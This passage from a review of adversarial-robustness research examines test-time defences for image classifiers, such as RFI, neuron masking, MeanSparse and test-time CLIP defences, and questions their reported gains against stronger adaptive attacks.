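3. For each class, give each direction the score s_c(u_i) = λ_i(β_cᵀu_i)².
4. Keep the K directions with the highest scores for each class and remove all others from the last layer's weights. By default, K is the number of classes.

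A direction scores highly if the features of real images are large along it and the class relies on it. A small perturbation should have less influence along such a direction than along one where the features of real images are usually tiny. RFI makes this change once, so the network classifies images as fast as before. It needs training images, but 100 per class were enough for a small gain on a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

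The result is an ordinary network with no search or randomness, so standard attacks can target it directly. Singh and colleagues report these accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. They found the best K for each network by trying several values.

| Base classifier | No defence | RFI, default K | RFI, best K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engstrom | 49.25% | 50.75% | 50.98% |
| Rice | 53.42% | 54.64% | 54.86% |
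| Carmon | 59.53% | 60.72% | 61.02% |
| Wang | 67.31% | 67.29% | 67.50% |

The gain shrinks to 0.19 points on the Wang network, the strongest of the four. Singh and colleagues argue that even small gains are significant on such highly optimised networks, but this one is only 19 images out of 10,000 and required tuning K.

Some of the other gains are also doubtful. Accuracy under AutoAttack cannot be higher than accuracy under any one of its four attacks, yet the Carmon network with the best K scored 60.38% under the FAB attack alone, which is below its reported AutoAttack accuracy. RFI therefore gained at most 0.85 points on this network, not the reported 1.49. The Rice results have a similar inconsistency.

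Singh and colleagues report larger gains, of 4.5 to 8.9 points, on four adversarially trained networks whose logits they had first rescaled to make the confidences more accurate. But in a transfer attack, which used images made by attacking the base networks, the RFI versions were 0.8 to 2.8 points less accurate than the base networks. The direct attacks on RFI must therefore have missed many adversarial examples. Rescaling the logits can cause this by weakening the gradients that PGD uses.

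### Masking neurons

Kulkarni and Weng observe that when an attack changes a label from "cat" to "dog", activity falls in the neurons most important to "cat" and rises in those most important to "dog". Their defence tries to prevent this shift by switching off neurons that are unimportant to the predicted class.

They first rank the neurons of one late layer for each class. One way is to switch off each neuron in turn and measure how much the class's logit falls, which took 28 minutes for 512 neurons. A faster method takes two minutes and uses CLIP to compare each neuron's responses with the class names. Both rankings use the training images.

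At test time, the network classifies the image once to choose a class, then again with a mask that leaves only that class's important neurons active. If the first pass chooses the wrong class, the mask keeps the wrong neurons active. Kulkarni and Weng recognise that an attack on the base classifier would defeat the defence, so they average the first pass over several noisy copies of the image. Since the mask helps only when the first pass chooses the right class, much of the protection against such an attack must come from the noise.

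The defence takes about twice as long as the base classifier. It gained 2.6 points on CIFAR-10, and an average of 4.9 on CIFAR-100 and 2.8 on ImageNet. Under attacks designed for the defence, the gain was about 1.5 points, though Kulkarni and Weng describe this figure as an average in one place and a maximum in another. This is less than DRQ's 5.15 points on the Wong network, but the defence used a tiny fraction of the computation, and the attacks targeted the masking itself.

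### Gains on the strongest networks

The strongest CIFAR-10 network is the most demanding test for an added defence. MeanSparse (2024) suppresses small variations of a trained network's features around their averages. Under standard AutoAttack, it appeared to raise the leading network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, which Bunzel's survey gives as the highest. But RobustBench also records an attack that uses BPDA to get around the new operation, which lowers robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without MeanSparse.

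The same thing happened with other networks and methods:

| Added method | Dataset | Base network | With the method, AutoAttack | With the method, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.67% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| SODEF | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In each case, a better attack reduced the network's robust accuracy to below what it was without the defence. For SODEF, a transfer attack from the base network was enough. On ImageNet, MeanSparse appears to raise the Swin-L network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 59.56% to 62.12%, but the CIFAR results are a good reason to doubt this gain until someone tests it with a similar adaptive attack.

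MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one without further training, is arguably more useful. On CIFAR-10 it reaches 95.19% clean accuracy, and 69.71% robust accuracy under an attack adapted to it. Its clean accuracy is higher than that of the leading robust network, but its robust accuracy is four points lower.

No one appears to have tested DRQ on a network as strong as the current leader. When Schwinn and colleagues tested DRQ on CIFAR-10 under l-infinity attacks, their strongest network was the Gowal network, where DRQ gained 2.90 points. Even if DRQ added as much to the leader, researchers would need to confirm the gain with an attack through the whole defence. So far, no test-time method has shown a clear improvement in robust accuracy on the strongest networks under such an attack.

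### Fine-tuning CLIP

For CLIP, the training alternative is adversarial fine-tuning, which continues training the finished model on attacked images. The supplement to *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* compares four fine-tuning methods with test-time defences on five datasets, using a ten-step PGD attack at 4/255. The table gives average accuracy in percent. Brackets show the size of the attacks used in fine-tuning, where the supplement gives it.

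| Method | Type | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | no defence | 67.13 | 0.15 |
| CLIP-FT | fine-tuning | 65.90 | 1.72 |
| TeCoA (1/255) | fine-tuning | 50.77 | 9.47 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | fine-tuning | 47.77 | 12.95 |
| PMG-AFT (1/255) | fine-tuning | 53.29 | 11.41 |
| PMG-AFT (4/255) | fine-tuning | 50.79 | 15.14 |
| FARE (1/255) | fine-tuning | 59.08 | 3.35 |
| FARE (4/255) | fine-tuning | 57.75 | 6.53 |
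| TTC | test-time | 64.39 | 23.93 |
| MAC | test-time | 66.55 | 36.83 |

The test-time defences lost much less accuracy on clean images than TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE. TTC lost less than 3 points and MAC less than 1, while those three networks lost 8 to 19. CLIP-FT lost only 1.2 points but gained almost no robustness.

The accuracies under attack cannot be compared in the same way, because the attacks on the fine-tuned models targeted the complete classifier, while those on TTC and MAC ignored the defence. In the *ATAC* experiments, adaptive attacks of the same size lowered TTC's accuracy to less than 3% on six datasets, well below the 15.14% of the best fine-tuned model here. The datasets differ, but the drop is large enough to suggest that TTC's lead depends on the attacker not knowing about the defence. CLIP-MAD gives further reason to expect this.

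Even a longer attack that ignores the defence can change the results. With 100 PGD steps and ten other datasets, TTC had 6.8% accuracy on the same CLIP network, while MAC had 45.2% with its default settings. MAC's accuracy depended on slightly rotating, shifting and rescaling the image, and fell to 6.0% without these changes. The supplement describes an attack that takes the whole MAC defence into account, including the random views, but the comparison with fine-tuning does not use it.
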